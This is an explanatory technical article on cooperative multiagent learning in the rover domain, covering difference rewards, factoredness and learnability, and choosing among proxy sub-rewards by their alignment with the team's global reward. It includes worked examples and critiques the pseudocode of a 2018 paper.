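# Choosing among proxy rewards so that a cooperative team serves its global objective

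## Team rewards, proxy rewards and the rover task

Cooperative multiagent learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents, such as robots or programs, learn by trial and error to do a job together. A single score measures how well the whole team does what the designer wants, but agents often cannot learn much from it because an untrained team may go a very long time without earning any of it. Designers therefore add simpler proxy rewards, each for one part of the job. Each proxy is right only in some situations, so the agent has to choose which one to follow and when.

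In *Learning in Complex Domains*, a 2018 workshop paper from Oregon State University, Klinkhammer, Yates and colleagues proposed a way for agents to choose among proxy rewards. Each agent learns a separate behavior for each proxy, and at every step it uses the behavior whose proxy agrees best with the team's score at that place and time.

### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. The state is the full condition of the world at one moment, including the position of every robot and object. An agent rarely has access to the full state, so it picks an action based on an observation, which is a partial and perhaps noisy reading of the state. All the agents act at once, their joint action moves the world into a new state, and the cycle repeats until the episode (one run of the task) ends. Klinkhammer and colleagues use "agent state" for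 what a single agent senses, so "state" in their paper can mean much less than the condition of the whole world.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions based on what it senses. A reward is a number that rates what happened. In the rover experiments, the policy is a neural network, and learning means changing the network's numerical weights so that the agent collects more reward.

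The global reward, G, is the whole team's score. In the formal setting of *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer, 2026), the team receives G once, at the end of the episode, while each agent can also receive its own reward at every step. A sub-reward is a simpler proxy reward for one component of the task. A sub-policy is a policy an agent has learned from only one sub-reward.

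Klinkhammer and colleagues explain this with soccer. G is the result of the match, a win or a loss. A player has to pass, control the ball, shake off defenders and shoot, but the result is a single number for all of those actions. Knowing how to score from a teammate's corner kick is very useful but irrelevant for most of the match, so a player who learns only from results gets almost no information about it. Learning it is even harder because it depends on teammates. A header goes in only if someone else kicks a good cross and others clear the defenders at the same moment, and a team of untrained players will almost never do all of this by chance.

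Sub-rewards divide the game into separate skills. One might reward completed passes and another shots on goal, so a player can practise each without interference from the rest of the match. The player learns a set of sub-policies, each good at one thing, but still doesn't know when to use them. For example, a player who always follows the passing sub-reward will pass in front of an open goal.

Khadka, Majumdar and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination*, also use soccer to describe how team rewards and individual rewards each fail on their own. The team reward is sparse, so most of what the agents do earns nothing, and agents that train on it alone usually fail or need a great deal of practice. The agents' own rewards are dense and give feedback at nearly every step, but an agent that trains only on them does not learn the team's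 objective. Klinkhammer and colleagues object to combining the rewards in a sum with fixed weights because passing would then get the same weight in midfield as in front of the goal.

### Credit assignment and the difference reward

When a team earns a reward, it can be hard to work out who earned it. Agogino and Tumer (2004), in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, distinguish two forms of this problem. Structural credit assignment means finding out which agent contributed, for instance how much one robot soccer player had to do with a win. Temporal credit assignment means finding out which action contributed. The winner of a game of checkers made many moves, and it may be hard to tell which of them mattered and which did harm. A team that receives G only at the end of an episode faces both problems. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent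 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes dividing up a team reward as a key bottleneck.

When all agents share a team reward, each agent has less influence over it as the team grows. *Multirobot Coordination for Space Exploration* (Yliniemi, Agogino and Tumer, 2014) considers 100 agents whose contributions simply add up, so each controls about 1 percent of its reward. An agent can sit idle while the others happen to do well, see its reward go up, and learn to stay idle. Rewarding each agent for its own output removes that noise but can work against the team's objective. A rover rewarded for the number of photographs it takes of interesting rocks has full control over its reward, but a team of such rovers may return with hundreds of photographs of the same rock.

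The difference reward, D, is an attempt to avoid both faults. For agent i it is

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

where z stands for the whole system, with all the agents and what they do, and z₋ᵢ is the same system without agent i. So D is the actual global reward minus what the global reward would have been had the agent not been there. The idea has a forerunner in the "wonderful life utility" of *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, a 1999 report by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, which compares the world's score with the score if an agent "had never existed".

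Agent i has no influence on the second term, which is calculated for a world without it. If the other agents' actions stay fixed, anything i does therefore changes D and G by the same amount. Researchers call a reward "factored" when, under this condition, it moves in the same direction as G. The subtraction also removes much of the other agents' contribution, so an agent's own actions show up more clearly in D than in G.

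In this example, two rovers, A and B, can observe a target worth 6. Only the closest observation counts, and G is the target's value divided by the closest rover's distance from it.

- A is 2 units from the target and B is nowhere near. G is 6/2 = 3. Without A it would be 0, so A's difference reward is 3.
- B now drives up and also stops 2 units away. G is still 3. Remove either rover and the other one still earns the 3, so both difference rewards are 0.
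- B goes instead to a second target, worth 4, and stops 2 units from it. G rises to 3 + 2 = 5. A's difference reward is 3 and B's is 2.

If B learned from G, it would receive 3 for the redundant observation and 5 for the useful one, and any movement by A could obscure the difference. With D, B would receive 0 and 2. D takes extra computation because it requires evaluating G for a situation that never occurred. Yliniemi and colleagues report that a rough approximation often does much better than G alone.

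### The rover task

Most of the evidence about choosing among proxy rewards comes from one simulation, usually called the rover domain, which is motivated by planetary exploration. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover around a canyon in time, and several cheap rovers that act on their own may serve better than a single expensive one. *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-rover Systems* (Agogino and Tumer, 2004) gave an early full description of the simulation, and the version Klinkhammer and colleagues used in 2018 keeps most of it.

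The world is a flat plane with rovers and points of interest, or POIs. Each POI has a fixed position and a value, which in the 2018 version is a random number between 4 and 10. At each time step, a rover divides its surroundings into four quadrants. It has two sensors for each quadrant, one for POIs and one for other rovers, which gives it eight inputs. The POI sensor divides the value of each POI it can detect in its quadrant by its distance from the rover, then adds up the results. The rover sensor measures the density of rovers in the same way.

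These sensors are coarse. If a quadrant holds one POI of value 8 at distance 4 and another of value 5 at distance 10, the POI sensor reads 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. A single POI of value 5 at distance 2 gives the same reading. The rover can tell roughly how much value lies in that direction, but not how many POIs there are or exactly where they are.

The rover's neural network takes these eight numbers as input and outputs two, dx and dy, which set the rover's movement for the next step. In Agogino and Tumer's version, the network was very small, with ten hidden units.

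Two rules decide whether a POI pays. The observation radius is the distance within which a rover can observe the POI. The coupling requirement is the number of rovers that must observe it at the same time for it to count. Klinkhammer and colleagues set the coupling requirement to three and, in their team trials, the radius to 4 units. The reward from a POI is its value divided by the average distance of its three nearest rovers, provided that all three are within the radius. Summed over all POIs:

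G = Σₚ Iₚ · Vₚ / [(δₚ₁ + δₚ₂ + δₚ₃) / 3]

Vₚ is the value of POI p, and δₚ₁, δₚ₂ and δₚ₃ are the distances of its nearest, second-nearest and third-nearest rovers. Iₚ is 1 if all three distances are below the observation radius and 0 otherwise. The 2018 paper writes this condition as an equivalent product of three indicators, one per rover. The team receives its reward at the end of the episode, based on the entire paths of all the rovers.

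Suppose a POI has value 6 and the rovers are at distances 1, 2 and 3. The average distance is 2, so the reward is 6/2 = 3. If the third rover moves out to 3.9, the average rises to 2.3 and the reward falls to about 2.6. If it moves past the radius of 4, the reward drops to 0. The other two rovers have not moved and are still observing the POI, but they receive the same reward as if they had driven away from it.

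Researchers use the term tight coupling for tasks like this, in which several agents must act together before any of them earns anything. Aydeniz and colleagues stress that partial coordination yields no feedback. A rough calculation illustrates how much harder this makes exploration. Suppose each of three rovers, wandering at random, has a 10 percent chance of being within range of a certain POI. The chance that at least one is there is about 27 percent, but the chance that all three are there is 0.1 percent.

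Tight coupling also changes D. *Graphical Models in Continuous Domains for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Proper and Tumer, 2013) gives the same global reward for any coupling requirement N, along with the matching difference reward. In the example above, with exactly three rovers in range at distances 1, 2 and 3, each rover's difference reward is the full 3, because the observation fails if any one of them is missing. If a fourth rover is at 3.5, it can replace one of the others, so the nearest rover's difference reward drops to about 0.9 and the third-nearest's to about 0.2, while the fourth rover gets 0. With only two rovers in range, every rover gets 0, and this is the main source of D's trouble in tightly coupled tasks.

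Klinkhammer and colleagues chose the task because it is difficult. Over much of the plane, a small move by one rover leaves G unchanged, so G can't guide the rover there. Their sub-rewards provide guidance by rewarding proximity to a POI or to other rovers. Both kinds are useful for a team that must gather three rovers at one POI, but neither is enough alone.

"The rover domain" is a family of tasks, and a score on one version is a poor guide to performance on another. Khadka and colleagues, for example, replaced the quadrants with finer sensors that read the surroundings at 10-degree resolution. *Entropy-Augmented Multi-Objective Policy Optimization in Multiagent Systems* (Santos, Aydeniz and colleagues, 2026) still uses the task, but adds a condition on how long the rovers stay at a POI.

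| Version | What earns the team reward | Coupling requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Agogino and Tumer (2004) | POI value over the squared distance of the closest rover, summed over time steps | 1 |
| Proper and Tumer (2013) | POI value over the average distance of the N closest rovers within the radius | 1 or 3 |
| Klinkhammer and colleagues (2018) | The same, with N = 3 | 3 |
| Khadka and colleagues (2020) | Percentage of POIs observed by the end of the episode | 1 to 7 |
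| Santos and colleagues (2026), second experiment | 1 point for near POIs, 3 points for far ones | 1 for near POIs, 2 for far ones |

### Cooperative coevolution

Klinkhammer and colleagues train the rovers' networks by cooperative coevolution, which Mitchell Potter and Kenneth De Jong introduced in 1994. Evolutionary training suits this kind of task because it needs only one number at the end of an episode, called the fitness, and no information about how each action affected the fitness.

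Each rover has its own population of k networks. In each generation, the algorithm adds k successors to each population, typically copies of existing networks with random changes to their weights. It then forms 2k teams, drawing one network at random from each population for every team. Each team runs through a simulation, and the algorithm assigns its members a fitness based on what happened. It then cuts each population back to k networks, with those with higher fitness more likely to survive. Klinkhammer and colleagues trained the sub-policies with populations of 40 networks per rover for 1,000 generations.

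The credit assignment problem arises again in the choice of fitness. If the fitness is G, a capable network in a poor team gets the same low score as its teammates, and selection may discard it. Using D instead gives each member its own score. The fitness can also be a sub-reward, in which case the same procedure produces a sub-policy. After training, Klinkhammer and colleagues tested the evolved networks in a series of random worlds and kept the best one from each rover's population.

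## Theory: what makes a proxy reward aligned with the global reward

Evolution raises whatever fitness the designer supplies. Whether G, the team's score, also rises depends on how the two are related. Starting in the late 1990s, David Wolpert, Kagan Tumer and Adrian Agogino developed a theory of this relation, called the theory of collectives. They define a collective as a group of agents that each try to increase their own reward, while the designer cares only about G. The designer must find rewards that produce a high G when the agents pursue them.

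### Factoredness

Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, define alignment using the percentile of an agent's move among its possible moves, with everyone else's moves fixed. If six of an agent's ten possible moves would have earned a lower reward than the move it made, that move's percentile is 0.6. The percentile can be computed from the agent's own reward or from the global reward G. A system is factored if the two percentiles are equal for every agent at every joint move. Each agent's reward then ranks its moves exactly as G does, so a move that is better for the agent is also better for the team.

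Learning stops at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise its own reward by changing only its own move. In a factored system, that point is also a local maximum of G, meaning that no single agent could raise the team's score by acting differently.

Most proxies agree with G only some of the time, so it helps to have a degree of factoredness. Klinkhammer and colleagues take the idea from Agogino and Tumer (2008), in *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*. Kim, Van Stralen and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for an agent i with reward gᵢ:

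F(gᵢ) = Σ_z Σ_z′ u[(gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z′)) · (G(z) − G(z′))] / Σ_z Σ_z′ 1

Here z and z′ are joint moves, and the step function u is 1 if the number in the brackets is positive and 0 otherwise. The product is positive when gᵢ and G both go up or both go down between z and z′, so the formula gives the fraction of all pairs on which the two agree. Kim and colleagues print the sum without restricting the pairs, but the definition in words holds everything except agent i's action fixed, so z and z′ should differ only in that action.

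If every agent receives G, the system is trivially factored. D is also factored, because agent i cannot influence its second term. The same is true of any reward of the form "G minus something agent i cannot influence", which Tumer and Agogino call a difference utility.

### Learnability

Learnability is the ratio between an agent's influence on its own reward and everyone else's influence on it. In the form that Kim and colleagues use:

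λᵢ(z) = E[ |gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z with a different action for i)| ] / E[ |gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z with different actions for all the others)| ]

In the earlier example, rover A is 2 units from a target worth 6 and rover B is 2 units from another worth 4, so G is 3 + 2 = 5. Suppose each rover either stays or leaves, with equal probability. If B learns from G, its choice changes its reward by 2 or by 0, which is 1 on average. A's choice changes B's reward by 3 or by 0, which is 1.5 on average. The learnability of G for B is therefore 1/1.5, or about 0.67. With ten teammates like A, each at its own target, learnability falls to 1/15. B's difference reward is 2 whatever the others do, so the denominator is 0 and learnability is infinite.

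The general reason, according to *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures*, is that agent i's actions change G and D by the same amount, so both have the same numerator, but D usually has a much smaller denominator.

No reward, including D, can always do this well. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that a collective cannot in general be factored and have infinite learnability for all its agents. For example, with the two targets worth 6 and 4, B should go to whichever one A is not at. A reward that depended only on B's actions would rank the targets the same way wherever A was, so it would be wrong in one of the two cases.

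Tumer and Agogino use a company to illustrate the two properties. Employees with stock options gain when the company gains, so their pay is factored. In a large company, though, an employee can't easily see how their work affects the share price. Options work better in small companies because learnability is higher there.

For a team to reach a high G, its agents must find moves that raise their own rewards, which is easier if those rewards are learnable. Factoredness ensures that these moves also raise G. The team may still settle on a poor local maximum, and whether it does depends more on how widely the agents explore than on their rewards.

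Another difference utility subtracts the average value of G over the agent's possible actions, instead of its value with the agent removed, as D does. Under fairly mild approximations, this has the highest learnability of any difference utility. But it is circular, because the average depends on how often the agent takes each action, and those frequencies change once the agent starts learning from the new reward. Tumer and Agogino get around this by assuming that every action is equally likely, or by replacing the agent's action with a fictitious average action.

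They tested these rewards on a 20-by-20 grid where 40 agents had 20 steps to collect tokens of different values, with the most valuable tokens in one corner. Agents that each learned from the value of their own tokens did worse than random movement because they all crowded into the corner. Agents that learned from G did slightly better but learned slowly. Agents that learned from D did very well, and those that learned from the version with the average action were almost optimal. The task involves no tight coupling, since a single agent can always collect a token, so the results are weak evidence about tasks in which three rovers must meet.

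Colby and Tumer (2015), in *A Replicator Dynamics Analysis of Difference Evaluation Functions*, proved a result that comes closer to such tasks. They model two agents whose actions become more or less common depending on how their rewards compare with the average. Suppose the best joint solution needs an action whose reward is currently below average because the partner rarely does its part. They show that this action will be more common in the next generation under D than under G.

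The proof also gives the reason, which is less impressive than the theorem. In this model, D adds the same positive constant to every action's payoff, which makes the relative differences smaller and selection weaker. Take two equally common actions that currently pay 2 and 6, in a game whose highest payoff is 10, and suppose the best solution needs the action that pays 2. That action's share falls from 50 percent to 25 percent under G and to 40 percent under D. The action still declines under D, but more slowly, so the partner has more time to learn its part. For the same reason, a good action that already pays more than average spreads more slowly under D.

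Researchers still use both properties. Kim and colleagues argue that QMIX and similar methods, which learn to split the team's expected reward into a part for each agent, achieve high factoredness but do not explicitly account for learnability. They argue that this limits these methods in complex tasks with many agents.

### Local alignment

A factored reward has to be right everywhere. Klinkhammer and colleagues gave up this requirement in 2018. They keep several sub-rewards that are each wrong in many places and look for the places where each one is right. Their starting point is a condition on slopes. A sub-reward R is aligned with G at state s if

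sign(∂R(s, a)/∂a) = sign(∂G(s, a)/∂a)

where a is the agent's action. A small change in the action has to move R and G in the same direction. If the condition holds only in some neighborhood of states, R is locally aligned there.

To compare sub-rewards, they turn the condition into a score for a set of states S₀, which may contain just one state:

A(R; G) = Σ_s Σ_a Σ_a′ u[(R(s, a) − R(s, a′)) · (G(s, a) − G(s, a′))] / Σ_s Σ_a Σ_a′ 1

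This is the factoredness formula with the states limited to S₀ and the joint moves replaced by the agent's own actions. It doesn't include learnability, which the training setup partly addresses, for example by training the "go to POI" policy with a single rover in the world, where no teammate can affect its reward.

Suppose a rover has four possible moves. Going north would make it the third rover at a point of interest (POI), and no other move changes the team's reward.

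| Move | G | "Go to rover" | "Go to POI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| South | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| East | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| West | 0 | 2 | 2 |

There are 4 × 4 = 16 ordered pairs of moves, including each move paired with itself. G is higher for north than for the other three moves, which all have the same G. The "go to rover" reward is also higher for north than for the other three, so it agrees with G on three comparisons. Each comparison appears twice, once in each order, so the score is 6/16, or 0.375. The "go to POI" reward is lower for north than for the other three and scores 0. The rover should therefore use its "go to rover" policy, which takes it north.

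Only the signs of the differences matter. If G were 300 for north instead of 3, the scores would be the same. This avoids having to convert distances to rovers and values of POIs into a common unit. But it also means that a mistake in ranking two nearly worthless moves counts as much as a mistake that loses the whole reward.

A tie counts as disagreement because u is 0 when its argument is 0. Every action ties with itself, so with n actions at least n of the n² pairs contribute nothing. The score therefore cannot exceed 1 − 1/n, or 0.75 for four actions, even if one compares G with itself. Ties in G lower this maximum further. In the table, G distinguishes only 6 of the 16 ordered pairs, so the best possible score is 0.375 and "go to rover" agrees with G perfectly. Scores are therefore only useful for comparing sub-rewards at the same state.

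If all of the agent's actions give the same G, every sub-reward scores 0. "Go to POI" also scored 0 in the table, but because it ordered the actions wrongly in every comparison that mattered. A score of 0 can therefore mean either that a sub-reward is harmful or that G doesn't vary, so its alignment can't be measured. Klinkhammer and colleagues treat the areas where G is flat as ambiguous and leave them blank on their map of the most aligned rewards, although a rover most needs a proxy in those areas.

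### When the higher score picks the worse action

Klinkhammer and colleagues write that the most useful sub-reward at a given state and time is the one most aligned with G. Under their own score, this is not true in general. The following counterexample is original arithmetic and does not come from any of the papers. An agent has five actions and two proxies, X and Y:

| Action | G | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
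| 1 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

X ranks the actions 5, 1, 2, 3, 4. It agrees with G on all six comparisons among actions 1 to 4 and disagrees on the four that involve action 5, so it scores 12/25, or 0.48. Y ranks them 1, 5, 4, 3, 2. It agrees with G on the four comparisons that involve action 1 and gets the other six backwards, so it scores 8/25, or 0.32.

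Selecting by alignment score would choose X. A policy that has learned X well takes action 5 and earns 0, while one that has learned Y takes action 1 and earns 10. Choosing an action at random would earn 3.2 on average. The mismatch arises because the score depends on how a proxy ranks all the actions, but the agent takes only the top-ranked one.

The problem largely disappears if G and the proxies are smooth and the agent's steps are small. Each reward is then approximately linear over the available moves, so only the angle θ between the gradients of the proxy and G matters. If the rover can move equally far in any direction, the score is 1 − θ/180° and the gain in G from following the proxy is proportional to cos θ, so a higher score always means a better move. The rover task breaks the smoothness assumption at the edge of the observation radius, where a small step by the third rover can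 create or destroy the whole reward from a POI.

Taking magnitudes into account does not reliably fix the score, because correlation also averages over all the actions. For the values in the table, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation with G is 0.24 for X and 0.84 for Y, which correctly ranks Y above X. But with ten actions whose G runs evenly from 9 to 0, and evenly spaced proxies built on the same pattern, the correlation is 0.45 for X and −0.45 for Y, which again ranks X above Y.

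A more promising idea comes from *Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026), which studies a different kind of team, in which language-model agents each edit one part of a shared solution. Each agent uses an estimate of how its edits would change the global score. Ilin and Richtárik prove that the progress an agent can lose depends on the estimate's errors at only two candidates, the one that is truly best and the one the agent returns. In their robot-routing experiments, a bound covering every candidate would exceed 10,000, while the measured errors were 0 at the best candidates and averaged about 40 at the returned ones.

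The same reasoning applies to the five actions if each proxy is treated as an estimate of G. X is off by 6 at action 1, which is truly best, and by 5 at action 5, which it ranks first. The loss from choosing by X is therefore at most 6 + 5 = 11, and is actually 10. Y has no error at action 1, which is both the best action and the one it ranks first, so choosing by Y loses nothing. But this reasoning only works if the proxies are on the same scale as G, and rewards for approaching rovers or POIs usually are not.

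An agent that can calculate the score exactly must already know G for every action, so it could just take the action with the highest G. Over a single step, no choice among proxies can beat that. The score is useful only if the agent can't evaluate G while acting and has to rely on alignment values sampled beforehand, or if a sub-policy does something over many steps that a one-step comparison would miss.

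### What a one-step comparison leaves out

The score evaluates one agent's next action while holding its teammates fixed, so under tight coupling it misses most of the progress a team makes. Suppose three rovers are outside the radius of the only POI, which requires all three. No single move changes G, so every sub-reward scores 0 for every rover. If one rover happens to move into range, the score still gives the second no guidance. It can guide the third only after two have arrived.

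Ilin and Richtárik call such situations "single-block traps". Their proof that a team keeps improving assumes there are none. It requires that the gains agents can achieve by changing only their own parts add up to at least a fixed share of the remaining gap to the best solution. With the three rovers, these gains add up to 0 although the whole reward is still missing. D doesn't help either. It is perfectly factored, but each rover's D is 0 and no single move changes it.

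Holding teammates fixed also causes problems when several rovers move at once. Suppose four rovers are at a POI worth 8 and two are at a POI worth 4. Both POIs require three rovers, and all the rovers are close enough for each POI to yield its full value. The team earns 8. Any one of the four could raise the total to 12 by switching to the other POI, so the comparison favors switching for each of them. But if two switch, the first POI has only two rovers left and the total falls to 4. Ilin and Richtárik avoid this by using a coordinator that combines proposed changes only if they cannot interfere with each other or if it has tested the combination as a whole. Rovers that act on their own have no coordinator to make these checks.

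The comparison also leaves out time. Tumer and Agogino describe two agents on a row of squares with two tokens, worth 10 and 5. Agent 2 can take the 10 on its first step, but agent 1 is heading for the same token and would reach it one step later. Agent 2 could instead go the other way and collect the 5. A comparison over one step favors taking the 10, and the team ends up with 10 instead of 15. D, calculated over the whole episode, gives agent 2 nothing for taking the 10, because agent 1 would have collected it anyway, and gives it 5 for going the other way.

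Several later criteria address parts of this. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare the rankings of whole trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions, instead of single actions. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well a reward matches a person's preferences, but it can also compare two rewards:

σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

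P is the number of pairs that both rankings place in the same order, and Q is the number they place in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward being tested, and Y₀ is the number tied only under the reference. The result ranges from −1 to 1. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses the same formula.

Applied to the four moves in the first table, with G as the reference, this formula gives 0.71 for "go to rover" and −0.71 for "go to POI". If G is flat, it gives 0/0. It therefore separates a harmful sub-reward from one that can't be assessed against G, which the 2018 score does not do. It does not solve the problem of the top-ranked action, since X still scores higher than Y (0.2 versus −0.2).

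Using whole trajectories makes a bigger difference. In potential-based reward shaping, a designer can add a bonus to G for moving closer to a POI and an equal penalty for moving away. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, over an infinite horizon and with the same distribution of starting states, this leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged. Their coefficient would therefore rate the shaped reward as perfectly aligned with G. The one-step score would be 0 wherever G is flat, even while the shaped reward guided the rover to the POI. In their study with 11 practitioners, the coefficient helped people choose one reward function before training. But because it rates a reward for a whole task, it would not show which of two sub-rewards a rover should follow at a particular spot.

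Other work uses the word "alignment" differently. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) measures the correlation between the extra rewards that different agents receive at each step. This measure doesn't include G, so agents could be perfectly aligned with each other while all working against the team's objective. *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2024) is closer to the sign condition. Its method adjusts agents' learning direction so that individual and collective objectives agree, and in a two-player example a check on signs cut learning steps by about 15 percent. The check acts during training, so it doesn't help a trained agent choose between policies.

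Where G is flat, the most direct answer is to replace it with an estimate that isn't. In *Multi-level Fitness Critics for Cooperative Coevolution*, Rockefeller, Khadka and Tumer (2020) train a "fitness critic" that relates the score for a whole episode to the individual states and actions within it. In their tightly coupled rover tasks, only the teams with fitness critics learned effectively, and the other coevolved teams did not learn at all. They use the critic to evaluate policies, but it could also help choose among proxies by replacing G in the alignment score. The score could then distinguish between sub-rewards before two other rovers have reached the POI.

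## How an agent picks the most aligned sub-reward at each step

A rover can't calculate the alignment score during an episode because the score requires G. G depends on the position of every rover and point of interest (POI), and the rover has only its eight sensor readings. Klinkhammer and colleagues therefore make the comparison beforehand, in simulated worlds where a program can calculate G. They save the results, and each rover looks them up as it moves.

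### Training the sub-policies

The procedure starts with seven sub-rewards. "Go to POI" gives a rover the value of each POI within the observation radius, divided by its distance. Three "shared team" rewards reward rovers for being near one, two or three others, with larger rewards the closer they are. Three "exclusive team" rewards do the same, but each rover can count toward only one team. To calculate these, a program finds the rover with the tightest group around it, marks that group as a team, removes it and repeats with the remaining rovers. A large clump of rovers therefore receives less than it would from a shared-team reward.

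Each sub-reward has its own sub-policy, which evolves in a small, simple world. The "go to POI" policy trains with one rover and three POIs. The policy for the smallest shared team trains with two rovers and no POIs, and the policy for the exclusive team of four trains with twelve rovers. With 80 teams per generation, training one sub-policy takes 80,000 simulated episodes.

Training in such simple worlds can leave part of the network untrained. A rover that trains alone always reads 0 on its four rover sensors, so the weights attached to those sensors don't affect its fitness and evolution can't tune them. In a team of 18, those sensors read above 0, and the untrained weights affect how the rover moves. The random-world tests after training may eliminate the worst cases.

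### Storing and looking up alignments

A program then builds the table that the rovers will use. The procedure in the paper's text amounts to four steps:

1. Create a random world and record the eight sensor readings of every rover.
2. Perturb the world by moving the rovers, and compare how G and the sub-rewards change.
3. Store each rover's readings together with the sub-reward that agreed best with G.
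4. Repeat. Each set of readings keeps only one label, and a new label replaces the old one if it comes with a strictly positive change in the target objective.

A rover can move in infinitely many directions, so the program tests a sample of moves. With enough samples, the estimated score approaches the true one.

The stored readings go into a k-d tree, a data structure for finding the stored point closest to a new one without checking every one. Each point in the tree divides the remaining points by one coordinate, with lower values on one side and higher on the other. The next level uses the next coordinate, and so on through all eight coordinates.

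Suppose the tree holds three states that differ only in the POI and rover readings for one quadrant:

| Stored state | POI reading | Rover reading | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | "Go to POI" |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | "Go to rover" |
| C | 3.0 | 0.2 | "Go to POI" |

A is at the top and divides the others by POI reading, with B on the low side and C on the high side. Suppose a rover reads 0.5 for POIs and 0.125 for rovers. Its POI reading is below 2.0, so the search goes to the low side and finds B, at a distance of 1.375. A is 1.55 away, so B is still the closest. Every state on the high side has a POI reading of at least 2.0, which puts it at least 1.5 away, farther than B, so the search can skip that side. The rover takes B's label and uses the "go to rover" policy.

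This saves a lot of time in a large tree because the average search time grows with the number of levels, and a balanced tree with a million states has only about 20. The savings disappear if there are too few states for the number of coordinates. A common rule is that the number of states should be far above 2ᵏ for k coordinates. With eight sensors as the coordinates, 2ᵏ is only 256.

At each time step, the rover reads its sensors, finds the nearest stored state, feeds its own readings into the sub-policy listed for that state, and makes the move the sub-policy outputs. It can switch to a different sub-policy on the next step.

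### Where the pseudocode departs from the text

Algorithm 1, the paper's pseudocode for building the tree, describes a different rule. It takes two objectives, A and B, calculates both in a random world, perturbs the world, and calculates both again. If A is now larger than B, it stores policy A for every rover; otherwise it stores policy B. It never uses the initial values, so it doesn't measure whether either objective rose or fell, and G does not appear as a separate quantity.

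The two rules can lead to opposite choices. Suppose a rover is between two POIs, P and Q. P is worth 10, is 2 units away and has no other rovers near it. Q is worth 4 and is 3.5 units away in the opposite direction. Two teammates are each 1 unit from Q, one on each side of the rover's path. The rover moves half a unit toward Q. The table gives G and this rover's own part of two sub-rewards.

| | Before | After | Change |
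|---|---|---|---|
| G | 2.18 | 2.40 | +0.22 |
| "Go to POI" | 6.14 | 5.33 | −0.81 |
| Shared team of three | 0.27 | 0.32 | +0.04 |

G and the team reward both rise, while the POI reward falls because the rover is leaving P. The team reward is therefore the aligned one under the rule in the text, but Algorithm 1 compares 5.33 with 0.32 and stores "go to POI".

The reason is that the POI reward scales with the POI's value, while the team rewards have no such factor, so "go to POI" is usually larger at similar distances. If every POI were worth a twentieth as much, the POI reward would be 0.27 and the team reward 0.32, and the algorithm would store the team policy, although the move would be exactly as good as before. Comparing changes instead of final values would give the right answer here, but if two sub-rewards both rose, their scales would still affect which one was chosen, and neither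 would have to agree with G.

The pseudocode has other gaps:

- Both objectives are totals for the whole world, so every rover in a sample gets the same label, even if one should go to a POI and another should join a team.
- The algorithm records the rovers' readings once, before the perturbations, and each perturbation overwrites the labels for those same readings. Taken literally, only the last perturbation counts.
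- The storage step receives no score, so it cannot apply the text's rule that a positive change replaces an earlier label.
- A tie always goes to B. If no rover is near anything, both objectives may be 0, and the stored label depends on the order in which the designer listed them.
- The algorithm handles two objectives, and Klinkhammer and colleagues do not explain how they extended it to seven.

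It is unclear whether the published results came from the rule in the text or the one in the pseudocode. The paper's map of aligned rewards compares the slope of each sub-reward with the slope of G, which fits the text, so the pseudocode may summarize the actual program incorrectly. A program that followed the text would move one rover at a time, discard moves that leave G unchanged, and count how often each sub-reward changes in the same direction as G. Because it would compare only directions, the scale of the rewards would no longer matter.

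### The role of G

In direct training, G is the fitness, so a network survives or disappears according to the team's score. In alignment selection, G has no effect on the networks' weights. The designer uses it only to decide which finished sub-policy should act in which situation. (Later methods, such as the one that Yates, Aydeniz and Tumer (2021), in *Adaptive Multi-Fitness Learning for Robust Coordination*, describe, train the selector itself on G.)

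This helps under tight coupling, because the team doesn't need to score by accident before it can learn anything. It also makes the sub-policies reusable. If the coupling requirement dropped from three to two, the sub-rewards would stay the same even though G changed, so the designer would only have to rebuild the tree.

This limits the rover to the moves its sub-policies would make, so with seven sub-policies it has at most seven moves to choose from at each step. If the best move is to wait beside a POI until two teammates arrive, but none of the sub-policies waits, the rover can't wait either. It also can't combine two sub-policies to head for a spot that suits both.

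The method also has three requirements. The most basic is that the designer must be able to calculate G for sampled worlds, including ones the team has never reached. This is possible in a simulator with a known formula for G, but not when the score is available only after a real mission.

The designer also has to write the sub-rewards by hand, and Klinkhammer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure for telling a good one from a bad one. The alignment score only compares the sub-rewards on the list, so an agent can pick the best of a poor set without any sign that a useful one is missing.

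Finally, the eight readings must differ between situations that call for different behavior. If each rover counts as 1 in the sensor's sum, two rovers 4 units away give a reading of 0.5, and so does a single rover 2 units away. A third rover would complete the observation if two were already at a POI, but a second would earn nothing if only one were there. If the POI readings also match, the tree can store only one label for both cases. Because a positive change replaces an earlier label, that label may come from the one sampled world in which the move succeeded, even if it failed in most others.

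### When G is flat

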